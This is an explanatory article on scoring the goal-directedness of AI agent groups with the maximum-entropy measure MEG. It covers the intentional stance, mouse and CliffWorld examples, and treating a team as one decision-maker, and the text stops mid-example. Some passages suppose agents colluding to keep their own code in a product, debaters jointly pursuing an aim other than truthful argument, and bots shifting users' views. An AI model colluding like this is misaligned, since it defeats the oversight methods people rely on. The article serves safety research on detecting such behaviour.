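# Measuring how goal-directed a group of AI agents is

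## What a goal-directedness score is, and why anyone would score a group

Goal-directedness is the extent to which a system behaves as though it were pursuing some outcome. Researchers in AI safety have proposed several ways to quantify it, nearly all for single systems, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model. But AI agents, meaning programs that choose and carry out actions with little supervision, increasingly work in groups. Suppose a company runs two hundred agents that write code, review it and pass messages to one another, each with a narrow assignment. Does the group as a whole pursue a goal, and could it be one that no individual agent has?

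The question is less hypothetical than it was. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), which models mathematically how populations of agents settle into roles, cites a growing number of deployed collectives that organised themselves through message boards, sharing strategies and handing out subtasks. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of them general on its own. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists large collectives among four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, though it leaves open whether many copies of one model gain much from working together. These works mostly concern what groups can do, and measuring what a group is trying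 to do requires an account of goals that does not depend on examining an individual mind.

### Predicting with a goal and without one

The philosopher Daniel Dennett supplied that account in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which considers how an opponent might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. The opponent could trace the machine's physical state and apply the laws of nature, which Dennett called the physical stance. Or the opponent could read the program and assume that it runs as written, which he called the design stance. Neither method is practical against a good program. The opponent does better to ask which move would be most rational for a player that wants to win, given the rules and the position. This is the intentional stance, in which we predict a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett's other example was a mouse that can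 see a cat at one hole and cheese at another. We can predict which way it will go without knowing anything about maze experiments.

People choose a stance for practical reasons, so a repairman and an opponent can take different stances toward the same computer. The computer doesn't have to be conscious. Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". The idea can therefore be used for groups, since they have behaviour to predict even though they have no brain to examine.

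A supposed goal has to improve on what one could have predicted without it. Otherwise the intentional stance would fit everything, a worry that *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) illustrates with the lectern in a lecture room. One could describe the lectern as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but the prediction is useless because everyone already knew that.

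This idea can be turned into a number by predicting the behaviour with and without the goal, then subtracting to find how much the goal improves the prediction. Dennett's remarks on chess already suggest this approach. A typical position allows many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have any merit. Assuming that the opponent wants to win may not single out one move, but it shifts most of the probability onto those few.

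### A mouse, some cheese and 0.19 nats

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) do this subtraction for another mouse in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. The mouse starts in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right. It sees where the cheese is, then moves left or right. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action for each possible observation. In one example, the policy moves the mouse toward the cheese with probability 0.8.

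To test whether the mouse is after the cheese, we have to define that goal using a target variable and a utility function. The *target variable* is the feature of the world that the supposed goal is about, here whether the mouse gets the cheese. The *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the supposed agent prefers, such as +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.

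A *causal influence diagram* is a causal graph that marks which variables are decisions and which are utilities. In the mouse's diagram, an arrow runs from the cheese's position to the mouse's move, because the mouse sees the cheese. Arrows also run from the position and the move to the outcome, and from the outcome to the utility. An ordinary causal graph would have the same arrows among position, move and outcome. Marking the move as a decision and adding a utility expresses the hypothesis being tested. Causality matters because pursuing a goal means acting on the world to bring something about. The mouse's moves don't affect the weather, so the mouse scores exactly zero for any supposed preference about sunshine.

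Before the mouse moves, a forecaster states a probability for each possible move. The forecaster's grade, called the *log-probability*, is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the move the mouse actually made. The grade is measured in *nats*. Its best value is 0, for a forecaster who was certain and right, and it falls as the stated probability falls. If there are two possible moves, a forecaster with no idea which one the mouse will make gives each a probability of one half and receives ln(1/2), or −0.693 nats, so the uncertainty in one fair binary choice is 0.693 nats.

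A second forecaster assumes that the mouse wants the cheese and gets it eight times in ten. In those eight cases the grade is ln 0.8, or −0.223, and in the other two it is ln 0.2, or −1.609, so the average is −0.50. The mouse's score is the improvement from assuming a goal, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. A mouse that never missed the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single left-or-right choice.

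The second forecaster had to get the mouse's skill right as well as its goal. A forecaster who expected the mouse to reach the cheese 99 times in 100 would average −0.93, worse than the forecaster with no idea, and one who was certain would score minus infinity the first time the mouse failed. Dennett advised starting from perfect rationality and revising downward as the evidence requires. *Maximum-entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), the score that MacDermott and colleagues define, makes this adjustment systematic by using whichever of all possible levels of skill predicts best.

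The "maximum entropy" in the name means that the forecaster assumes the most unpredictable policy with a given success rate. *Entropy* measures how unpredictable a policy is, again in nats: 0.693 for a coin toss between two moves, 0.50 for the 0.8 mouse, and 0 for a mouse whose moves are fully determined by what it sees. Many policies get the cheese 80% of the time. For example, a mouse could always succeed when the cheese is on the right and succeed 60% of the time when it is on the left. Nothing in the supposition "wants cheese, gets it 80% of the time" favours one side over the other, so the forecaster assumes the most unpredictable policy, which succeeds 80% of the time on both sides.

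An agent can be predictable and still score 0. A mouse that always turns left has zero entropy, but it finds the cheese only half the time. Its score for cheese is 0 because assuming that it wants cheese predicts its moves no better than a coin flip would. If the observer instead picks "being on the left" as the target variable, the same mouse scores the full 0.69, which is the same problem as with the lectern. MacDermott and colleagues note that every policy without randomness gets the highest possible score with respect to its own actions, so they want target variables that lie out in the world.

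Even with that precaution, MEG's comparison is a weaker test than Dennett's. He asked whether the goal predicts better than what we already knew, whereas MEG tests whether it predicts better than chance. MEG doesn't compare the left-turning mouse's supposed goal with the simpler explanation that the mouse just turns left. In 2018, Laurent Orseau and others did consider this kind of explanation, using Bayesian inference to decide whether a system is an agent or "just a device", which follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs and has no goal. MacDermott and colleagues call this work the closest to their own.

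### Goals, skill and agency

People easily confuse pursuing a goal with being capable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses termites to distinguish the two. A colony may be able to build a mound when a single termite can't, which is a difference in capability. The colony and the termite also differ in goals, because assuming that "it is trying to build a mound" predicts the colony's behavior well but a single termite's next action poorly. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) likewise distinguishes collective agency from the study of collective intelligence, which is more concerned with how well groups solve problems.

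*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Tom Everitt and colleagues defined a language model's goal-directedness relative to what the model is able to do, and found it distinct from performance. MEG does not adjust for ability. The 0.8 mouse gets 0.19 whether it is fully devoted to cheese but has poor eyesight, or sees perfectly well but cares only moderately about cheese. The same ambiguity will affect groups, so a team with one firm aim but bad communication could score low.

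A goal-directedness score is calculated the same way whichever philosophical account of agency is right. Jørgensen and colleagues treat an agent as something that responds rationally to a utility function, but they acknowledge that there is more to the concept. Many philosophers of group agency also require other features, such as shared intentions. Dennett, by contrast, argued in *True Believers* that being reliably predictable from the intentional stance is all there is to having beliefs.

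For anyone who wants to use the score, a more pressing dispute is whether it is objective. Dennett thought that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but that its success or failure is a perfectly objective fact. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and suggest studying how it emerges in systems of many agents instead. The left-turning mouse, which can score either 0 or 0.69, gives this view some support. Still, two observers who agree on the variables, the available actions and the baseline will compute the same score. This is a weaker kind of objectivity than Dennett had in mind, but it seems enough for comparing a group with its members, provided both scores rely on the same choices.

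Inverse reinforcement learning, an older line of research, works backwards from behaviour to the utility function that best explains it. It tries to identify *which* goal a system has, whereas MacDermott and colleagues measure *to what extent* it has one. Without that measurement, the identified goal can be uninformative. As Jørgensen and colleagues note, a utility function that ranks all outcomes equal is consistent with any behaviour and predicts nothing. When nobody knows the goal in advance, measuring goal-directedness also requires a search over possible goals. The measurer tries a family of utility functions over the target variable and keeps the highest score. For the mouse, only three cases need checking (it prefers cheese, it prefers no cheese, or it is indifferent). The search is much larger for a content recommender that someone suspects of steering its users' preferences.

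### Why anyone would score a group

Scoring a group matters for safety because several simple AI systems might, without anyone intending it, form what Jørgensen and colleagues call a "super-agent", with capabilities and goals that no member has. Developers who tested only the individual members could miss those capabilities and goals.

A group can have a goal that none of its parts has. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of actor-critic systems, a standard design in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards. The critic's objective is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor's is to pick the action that the critic rates highest. Neither part is maximising the reward itself, but the pair behaves as if it were.

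Engineers build actor-critic systems to do exactly that, but it is worrying when nobody planned it. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation bots on a social network that each only raise engagement or filter out unwanted content, but together systematically shift users' political views. Jørgensen and colleagues add debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other. The method relies on the debaters being real opponents. If together they pursue some aim other than truthful argument, the method's guarantees could fail, and examining one debater at a time might not reveal that shared aim.

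Some group dangers involve no group goal. Jørgensen and colleagues also mention agents under competitive pressure that quickly exhaust a shared resource. Each agent may be acting sensibly by its own standards, and neither the agents nor the group need be aiming to exhaust the resource, so a goal-directedness score is the wrong tool for this kind of danger.

In early 2025 Hammond and colleagues called the subject of super-agents quite speculative. They knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, and their nearest case was a swarm of simple termite-inspired robots that built structures without central coordination. The self-organised message boards of 2026 are evidence that agents coordinate unprompted, but not yet that a group has an aim of its own, since agents may share tips simply to finish the tasks they already have. A score would help distinguish a group with its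 own aim from agents that only coordinate, and Hammond and colleagues called extending existing goal-directedness measures to many agents a natural next step. Jørgensen and colleagues report, from their own survey, that formal work before theirs dealt only with individuals.

Scoring a group begins with an exact score for a single policy. The measurer then writes down the group's *joint policy*, the rule giving the probability of each combination of the members' actions, and decides whether the imagined single decision-maker sees everything that any member sees or only one member's information at each decision. Next, the measurer scores the members themselves and puts the scores on a common scale, because two perfect mice can reach 1.39 nats together merely by making two choices. The measurer also compares the single-agent explanation with the alternatives, that there are several agents with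 separate goals or no agent at all. If the single-agent explanation still fits best, the measurer intervenes, for instance by moving the cheese, and checks whether the group's behaviour changes as the supposed goal requires. All of this is harder with teams of language-model agents, since nobody can list every action open to them. Finally, the measurer considers whether a group that scores higher than any of its members has a goal of its own or scores higher because of how the measurement was set up.

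## Scoring a single policy by maximum entropy

The comparison that gave the mouse 0.19 nats is a special case of MEG, which MacDermott and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. They define MEG for any policy and utility function that can be represented in a causal influence diagram, whether the agent makes one decision or many, and whether it sees all of its surroundings or only part of them.

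### The most random policy for each level of skill

With utilities of +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese, a mouse that always gets the cheese has an expected utility of 1, a mouse that never gets it has −1, and other mice fall in between. For each attainable expected utility, the measurer finds the most random policy that attains it. These policies model an agent that cares about cheese at every possible level of skill, and the score uses the one that best predicts the real mouse's behavior.

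If an agent decides more than once, "most random" needs a careful definition. MacDermott and colleagues use *causal entropy*, which adds up the unpredictability of each decision given only what the agent knew when it made that decision. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that the ordinary entropy of the whole sequence of events also counts randomness in the environment, so maximizing it would favor actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. The primer also gives a reason for choosing the most random policy. If an adversary could pick the true policy from all those consistent with the known facts, a forecaster who assumes maximum entropy would have the best guaranteed average grade.

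The score of a policy π is

MEG(π) = max over m of E[ Σ ( ln m(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here m is one of the model policies, and m(d | s) is the probability it assigns to the agent's decision d after the agent has seen s. There are n available actions, so ln(1/n) is the grade for predicting that all of them are equally likely. The sum runs over the agent's decisions, and E averages over everything that can happen while the agent follows π. "Max over m" means that the measurer keeps the model with the highest average.

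For a single decision, every model policy is a Boltzmann policy, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility). The *rationality parameter* β sets how strongly an action's probability depends on its expected utility. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, at infinite β the model always takes a best action, and at negative β worse actions are more likely.

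The mouse's two moves have utilities +1 and −1, so the model makes the move toward the cheese e^(2β) times as likely as the move away. The real mouse moves toward the cheese four times as often as away (0.8 against 0.2), which gives β = ln 2. At this β, the model's expected utility matches the real mouse's, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the score is 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193 nats, the largest improvement over chance that any β gives. At β = 1, the model's predicted success rate is 88% and the improvement falls to 0.166 nats. At β = 2, the predicted rate is 98% and the predictions are 0.125 nats worse than a coin flip's. For a perfect mouse, the best β is infinite and the score is 0.693 nats.

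The score rises increasingly quickly as the mouse's success rate approaches 100%. A mouse that succeeds 60% of the time scores only 0.02, while one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.37, nearly double the score of the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Because log-probabilities add, the evidence accumulates over trials. If the 0.8 mouse succeeds in 16 of 20 trials, the total is 20 × 0.193 = 3.85 nats, so its moves are about 47 times as probable under the cheese-seeking model as under coin flips.

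A measurer who doesn't know the mouse's policy can average over recorded trials instead. MacDermott and colleagues describe this estimate as unbiased, which is true for any fixed β, but choosing β to fit the same trials biases it upward. After a single trial the score is 0.693 whatever the mouse did, because some model fits one move perfectly (with β at infinity if the mouse went toward the cheese, and at minus infinity if it went away). On average, a mouse that moves at random will appear to score about 0.05 after ten trials and 0.005 after a hundred. The bias is larger when the measurer also searches over utility functions, because there are more models to choose from.

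### Rescaling, bounds and sign

Utilities have no natural unit, so +2 and −2 describe the same preferences for the mouse as +1 and −1. MEG is also the same, because the best β halves from 0.69 to 0.35 when the utilities double. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change MEG either.

MEG adapts a technique from inverse reinforcement learning that fits a single model policy, with the sharpness built into the utility function. It would be simpler to put a known utility function straight into that model, which amounts to fixing β at 1, but the score would then depend on the units of utility. For a mouse that never misses, doubling the utilities would raise the average log-probability from −0.13 to −0.018, so the mouse would look more goal-directed even though its behavior hadn't changed. For the 0.8 mouse, doubling them would lower it from −0.53 to −0.82.

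MEG can't fall below 0, because the models always include the uniformly random policy, which scores 0. It also can't exceed the sum of ln n over all the decisions, since the best possible log-probability is 0. An agent reaches this upper bound if it follows the only optimal policy. When several actions are equally good, even an optimal policy scores less. For example, a mouse with four moves, two of which lead to cheese, can score at most ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69, below the upper bound of ln 4 = 1.39, because a mouse moving at random would succeed half the time.

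The ceiling rises with the number of decisions and the number of actions, so raw scores from different problems are hard to compare. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead measures a model's goal-directedness relative to its abilities, on a scale where 0 means that the agent does no better than random and 1 means that it makes full use of its capabilities. An agent that builds an imperfect tower of blocks because it can't measure the blocks well can still score 1 if it does its best. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated what the agent could do.

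For a known utility function, MEG depends on a policy only through its expected utility, at least in the settings where MacDermott and colleagues compute it. This follows from Gleave and Toyer's derivation, in which the average log-probability of an agent's decisions under one of these models equals β times the agent's expected utility, minus a quantity that depends on β and the environment but not on the agent. So a mouse that always succeeds when the cheese is on the right and succeeds 60% of the time when it is on the left scores 0.193, the same as a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time on both sides, although the first mouse is more predictable. The further expected utility is from what random behaviour would earn, the higher the score.

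The score rises as a policy does either better or worse than random behaviour. A mouse that runs *away* from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.193, with β = −ln 2. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely it is that the performance is an accident, and that consistently missing the cheese is no more accidental than consistently finding it. They acknowledge that one might prefer to call this mouse negatively goal-directed, and a footnote offers a signed variant that multiplies the score by −1 whenever the policy earns less than random behaviour would. The mouse then gets −0.193. The sign is useful only when the measurer has a particular utility function in mind, because if the search includes both "wants cheese" and "wants to avoid cheese", one of them will always give a positive score.

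### Goals that the agent cannot affect

The mouse scored 0 for sunshine because every policy earns the same expected utility when no causal path leads from the decisions to the utility. The only model policy is then the uniformly random one.

Rajcic and Søgaard test this property on some odd cases, including a mouse in a grid with no cheese. No strategy can get the mouse any cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for it. They accept that MEG gives this mouse 0, but point out that 0 is also the highest score that any behaviour could get there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed toward the cheese. That is correct, but it is a weak objection if the score measures evidence, because a grid without cheese provides no evidence about whether the mouse wants any.

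In another of their cases, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They are unsure whether the result about causal influence still applies, since the mouse's move may lead to different states with the same utility. That result isn't needed to find the score. By the definition, if all moves have the same expected utility, only the uniform policy is among the models and the score is again 0. The case does support their more general point that the answer depends on how the observer sets up the problem. An observer who gave a different utility to entering the black hole from the left could get a positive score from the same behaviour.

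### When nobody knows the utility function

When the goal is unknown, the measurer scores the policy against each utility function in a class of possible ones and keeps the highest score. Naming a target variable is a special case in which the class contains every utility function over that variable.

The target must include something the decisions affect, but it can include other things too. Suppose someone tells a robot at random to go to the kitchen or the garage, and it always obeys. If the target is only the room where the robot ends up, the score is 0, because the robot goes to each room half the time, as it would if it moved at random. If the target also includes the instruction, a utility function can reward being in the *requested* room, and the score rises to 0.693. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about any agent that receives its goal as part of its input, as most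 language-model agents do.

Adding variables to the target can raise the score but never lower it, because the measurer can always ignore them. The mouse in the earlier example always succeeds on the right and succeeds 60% of the time on the left. If the target includes the cheese's position as well as whether the mouse gets it, a utility function can value cheese on the right far more than cheese on the left, and the score rises from 0.19 to nearly 0.36. The higher score doesn't show whether the mouse prefers the right side or just sees poorly with its left eye.

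The score becomes worthless if the measurer can choose any utility function. For any deterministic policy, the measurer can invent one that gives 1 to whatever the policy does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The policy is then the only optimal one, so it gets the maximum score. In this sense, every deterministic system is fully directed at its own actions, including a thermostat or a program that prints the same word forever. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs would be uninformative.

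Choosing a target out in the world doesn't fully solve the problem, because an outcome can be little more than a copy of the action, as "being on the left" was for the left-turning mouse. A high score is stronger evidence of goal-directedness when the target lies further from the action and the agent has to adjust its actions more to reach it. Another suggested remedy is to penalise complicated utility functions.

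MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that bears on how distant the target should be. Suppose an agent's decisions affect a distant outcome T only through an intermediate state S, and that once we know S, also knowing the decisions doesn't help predict T. Then the agent's score for S is at least as high as its score for T. They call S a *pseudo-terminal goal* because the agent appears to want S for its own sake, even if it wants S only as a means to T.

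The proof converts any utility function over T into one over S by giving each value of S the average utility of the outcomes that follow it. Every policy then has the same expected utility under both functions, so both lead to the same model policies and the same score. A search over all utility functions on S will therefore find a score at least as high as a search over those on T. For example, if the mouse wants cheese only to stay alive, and its moves affect its survival only through the cheese, it will score at least as high for cheese as for survival.

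The condition about S is essential. The mouse's final position lies causally between its move and getting the cheese. But knowing the mouse's position isn't enough, because the cheese's position also matters and the mouse's move depends on it. A perfect mouse scores 0.693 for getting the cheese and 0 for being on the left, since it wants to be on the left only half the time.

When the condition holds, the theorem means that someone looking for long-term goals doesn't need to follow an agent's effects indefinitely, because an agent that is trying to influence next week must also show up as trying to influence tomorrow. However, MEG can't distinguish an agent that values tomorrow's state in itself from one that values it as a step toward something else.

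### Computing the score over many decisions

The definition of MEG covers many kinds of decision problem, but MacDermott and colleagues' algorithms are for *Markov decision processes* (MDPs). In an MDP, the agent sees the current state at each step and picks an action. The state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, and utility depends on the states visited. Most simple game worlds in reinforcement learning are MDPs.

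An action's value now includes what it makes possible later, so the model policy has to plan. It does this by *soft value iteration*, which works backwards from the last step. At the last step, the value Q of an action is just its expected utility. At every earlier step t, it is

Qₜ(s, d) = E[ Uₜ + (1/β) ln Σ exp(β Qₜ₊₁(s′, d′)) ]

where Uₜ is the utility at this step, s′ is the next state and the sum runs over the actions d′ available there. The model then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β Qₜ), as in the one-step case.

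Ordinary planning would use the value of the best next action instead of the logarithm of the sum. The logarithm is a softer version of this maximum, which allows for the model sometimes choosing worse actions and adds a bonus for randomness. At the 0.8 mouse's β of ln 2, the soft value of choosing between +1 and −1 is 1.32, made up of 0.60 in expected utility and a randomness bonus of 0.72 (0.50 nats of entropy divided by β). As β grows, the bonus shrinks and the soft value approaches the ordinary maximum of 1.

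The last step is to find the β that best predicts the agent. The algorithm starts from a guess, runs soft value iteration, and compares the real agent's expected utility with the model's. It raises β if the agent's expected utility is higher, since the model is then not rational enough, and lowers β if it is lower. The change in β is proportional to the gap between the two expected utilities, because that gap is the slope of the average log-probability with respect to β.

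For the 0.8 mouse, with β starting at 0 and a step size of 1, the model earns 0 and the mouse earns 0.6, so β rises to 0.6. The model then earns 0.537, and the gap of 0.063 raises β to 0.663. The next step raises it to 0.683, and it settles at 0.693. For a perfect mouse, the gap never fully closes and β rises forever, but the score converges to 0.693.

This procedure can't get stuck at a wrong answer. In MacDermott and colleagues' proof, expected utility in an MDP is a linear function of the policy, so the attainable utilities form an unbroken interval, and each of them has exactly one most random policy. For a single decision, linearity means that a mixture of two policies has the average of their expected utilities. Over several decisions, the action probabilities multiply, so expected utility is no longer linear in them, and Gleave and Toyer caution that the underlying optimisation problem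 is not convex in general. But expected utility is still linear in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, because it is a weighted sum of those frequencies. The model's expected utility always increases with β, so it matches the agent's at only one β. (If the decisions don't affect utility, every β gives the same random policy.) The argument assumes that each decision is made with full knowledge of the current state, which is often untrue for a group whose members have different information.

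When the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues represent it with a neural network and adjust its parameters along with β. The steps follow the same logic: the algorithm changes the utility function until the model visits the states that the agent visits. But now there may be many local peaks, and the search may stop at one that isn't the highest, so the result is a lower bound on the true score.

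### Experiments on a windy cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried both algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square further up than intended. The agent receives +10 in the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

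One experiment enlarged the goal region from one square to four and measured the goal-directedness of the optimal policy for each version. The scores, in nats, are totals over all the moves in a run, so they are much larger than the mouse's.

| Squares in the goal region | Score for the actual reward | Score found by searching over utility functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
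| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

MacDermott and colleagues report that the score for the actual reward falls as the task gets easier. They explain that when more policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. Their results fit this pattern up to three squares, but the score rises again at four.

The top row also shows that the search underestimated the maximum score. The actual reward, which scores about 37.8, is itself a utility function over states, and the network should be able to represent it closely. The maximum over all utility functions should therefore be at least about 37.8, but the search averaged only 34.3. Because the search can miss part of a known goal, a low score may not mean that a system has no goal.

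With larger goal regions, the utility function found by the search scores higher than the actual reward. With four squares, the scores are 35.4 and 18.9. The optimal policy consistently heads for the nearest goal squares and ignores the rest, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour better, even though the policy was optimal for the larger region.

Rajcic and Søgaard raise this as a general problem, asking how an observer could distinguish a goal, such as winning a tennis match, from a more detailed version of it, such as winning by a certain margin. MEG can distinguish the two in CliffWorld because it favours the more specific goal when that goal predicts the agent's behaviour better, but the researchers did not use that goal to produce the policy. The utility function with the highest score best summarises what the agent did, which may differ from what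 it would do if someone blocked the nearest squares.

The other experiment used policies that choose at random with some probability and otherwise act optimally. When 10% of choices were random, the score for the actual reward was 2.4, compared with 16.8 or more for optimal policies. It was 0.2 at 50% and below 0.01 from 70% upward. The search over utility functions gave scores of 26.1 at 10%, 2.9 at 50% and about 0.1 from 70% upward.

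The gap at 10% is striking because a policy that acts optimally nine times in ten seems strongly goal-directed. The likely reason is the cliff. A few random moves near it can lose the agent a lot of reward, and the score for a known reward depends only on how much reward the agent gets. A much more random policy could get equally little, so the low reward is weak evidence of a goal. The search can find a utility function that better describes where the agent is heading. A low score for a particular goal may therefore reflect a few damaging mistakes by an agent that is trying hard to achieve it.

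### What limits the measure

MacDermott and colleagues list several limits of MEG, one of which is that it can't be computed from recordings of behaviour alone. To build the model policies, the measurer must also know what other actions would have led to. The algorithms don't need an explicit causal model, but they require running different policies in the environment and observing the results. This is easy in a grid world but hard for a system that trades on a real market.

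*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* lists four strong assumptions under which behaviour can reveal an agent's goal: experiments are possible, everything relevant is observable, the agent maximises its utility perfectly, and it generalises perfectly to new environments. These assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. MEG doesn't require perfect maximisation, since β can fit any level of skill, but the other difficulties remain.

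The score can also take a lot of computation. Soft value iteration has to be repeated for each new β, and in large environments even one pass may be impractical. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop, in a world of forty squares, and call them preliminary.

The score depends on the choice of variables. Including the agent's actions can raise it to its maximum, while omitting what the agent cares about can lower it toward 0. The level of detail also matters, such as whether the target records only that the mouse got some cheese or also how much. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that a low score shows only a lack of evidence for goal-directedness, and the agent may still be goal-directed.

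MEG also depends only on behaviour in the situations the agent meets. Suppose two robots have identical rules except for their first move, which takes one into a workshop and the other into an empty hall. If the rules produce purposeful behaviour in the workshop and aimless wandering in the hall, the robots will get very different scores, even though they would act alike if put in the same place. Similarly, a utility function may predict well only because it happens to match the true goal in familiar conditions. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that intervening to change the conditions might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work.

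MacDermott and colleagues also see possible advantages in looking inside the system, because working out the algorithms that a neural network has learned might show which variables its goals involve, without guessing. In 2024 they considered this approach too immature to rely on, but they hope to combine it with MEG by searching over utility functions that take the network's internal states as input.

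## Modelling the group as one decision-maker

MacDermott and colleagues define MEG for a set of decisions in a causal graph, and the decisions don't all have to be made by one agent. The set could contain one mouse's first and second moves, or the moves of two different mice. The researchers didn't consider groups, but a measurer can use their formula to score one. To do so, the measurer has to describe the group as if it were a single agent, and different descriptions of the same behaviour can give very different scores.

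### Members, decisions, information and target

Suppose someone suspects that a few of the company's two hundred coding agents are working together to keep their own code in the product. The measurer has to decide which agents are in the group. Any agent outside it is treated as part of the environment, with its observed behaviour held fixed, and the group's model policies have to adapt to that behaviour. Leaving out an important member therefore changes the problem that the group appears to be solving. Including an irrelevant agent does less harm. In the pooled model, an agent that can't affect the target adds exactly 0 to the group's score, however regular its habits, because the supposed goal gives no reason to expect one of its actions over another.

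The measurer also has to define what counts as a group decision. Under Jørgensen and colleagues' formal rule for simplifying a detailed causal model, each variable in the simple model stands for a set of variables in the detailed one, and the sets may not overlap. So the measurer may combine a writer's action and a reviewer's action into one group decision about what to release, but can't then include the reviewer's action in a second group decision.

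The group can be modelled as one decision-maker in two main ways, which differ in the information behind each decision. The *pooled model* treats the group as one agent that sees everything the members see and picks all their actions together. In a causal influence diagram, this is a single decision with arrows from everything that any member observes. The *separate-information model* also treats the group as one agent with one utility function, but the agent makes each decision using only one member's information. Its diagram has one decision per member, with arrows only from what that member observes.

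Whether the model pools the members' information affects how it scores their messages. An agent that already sees everything gains nothing by sending itself a message, so the pooled model predicts that messages are random. Useful messages then raise the group's score only through the better actions that follow. In the separate-information model, members can gain by sending messages, so a well-chosen message raises the score directly.

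As with a single agent, the target variable should be something in the outside world. Testing whether the group's members "want to agree" is a mistake, because agreement alone doesn't show that a group is goal-directed. Two programs that each print the same word forever always agree.

### A team as one forgetful player

Game theorists say that a single agent has *imperfect recall* if it knows something when it makes one decision but not when it makes the next. A player with perfect recall remembers all of its earlier observations and actions.

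A team whose members all receive the same payoff is formally a single forgetful player. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) converts the team into one player by introducing a coordinator who plays for every member. The coordinator knows only what the member it is currently acting for knows, so when it moves from one member to the next, it must forget anything the next member doesn't know. Any forgetful player can also be converted into a team by assigning each situation in which it has to choose to a different person. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to influence diagrams, the family of graphs on which MEG is built.

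In these games, the members share a payoff. Someone measuring a group doesn't have to assume this about its members, because the shared utility function is the hypothesis being tested. The members may have different aims, or none.

The mathematician Harold Kuhn proved that a player with perfect recall can produce the same outcomes whether it tosses all its coins before the game or one at each decision. This can fail for a player that forgets, such as a team modelled as one player, because the team's members can use coins tossed together beforehand to link their actions, which they can't do with coins tossed separately.

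In an example from Carminati and colleagues, a team of two plays against an opponent. One member sees a random bit, 0 or 1, and then publicly announces either 0 or 1. The other member and the opponent each guess the original bit, and the team wins only if the teammate is right and the opponent is wrong. If the members randomise independently, the team can guarantee winning only a quarter of the time. If they instead toss a coin together in advance to decide whether the announcement will be true or inverted, the teammate can always decode it, the opponent learns nothing from it, and the team wins half the time.

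A team with no opponent gains nothing on average from shared coins, because some policy without randomness does at least as well. Shared coins still matter for MEG, because it compares behaviour with the most random policy at each level of success. MEG's definition gives each decision its own probabilities, so the separate-information model has no shared coins unless the measurer adds one. Fox and colleagues show how to draw one as an extra decision that depends on nothing and that every member sees.

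A more severe kind of forgetting applies to copies of a single program. Fox and colleagues call a player absent-minded if it can't tell whether it has already acted, so it must use one decision rule for several decisions. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that AI agents can be in this position when users run the same source code in many places, and that it can be useful to treat all the running copies as one agent.

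Suppose two identical copies receive identical instructions and succeed only if they pick different tasks out of two. If each independently picks the first task with probability p, they succeed with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals one half. They can therefore do no better than choosing at random, and on a scale where random choice scores 0, they score 0 however strongly the pair is directed towards dividing the work. If each copy's instructions contain a different serial number, their shared rule can use it to divide the tasks every time. Anyone scoring a group of copies should therefore check what, if anything, distinguishes them.

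### Two agents and a coin

The two models can give different results even when all the members have the same information. Suppose two agents see the same fair coin toss, and each then turns a key left or right. A lock opens if they turn their keys the same way. Both agents turn left for heads and right for tails, so the lock always opens. The supposed utility function is 1 if the lock opens and 0 if it doesn't.

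There are four combinations of turns, so a forecaster with no idea which will occur gives each a probability of 1/4 and receives ln(1/4), or −1.386 nats. The highest possible score is therefore 1.386 nats, twice the maximum for one binary choice.

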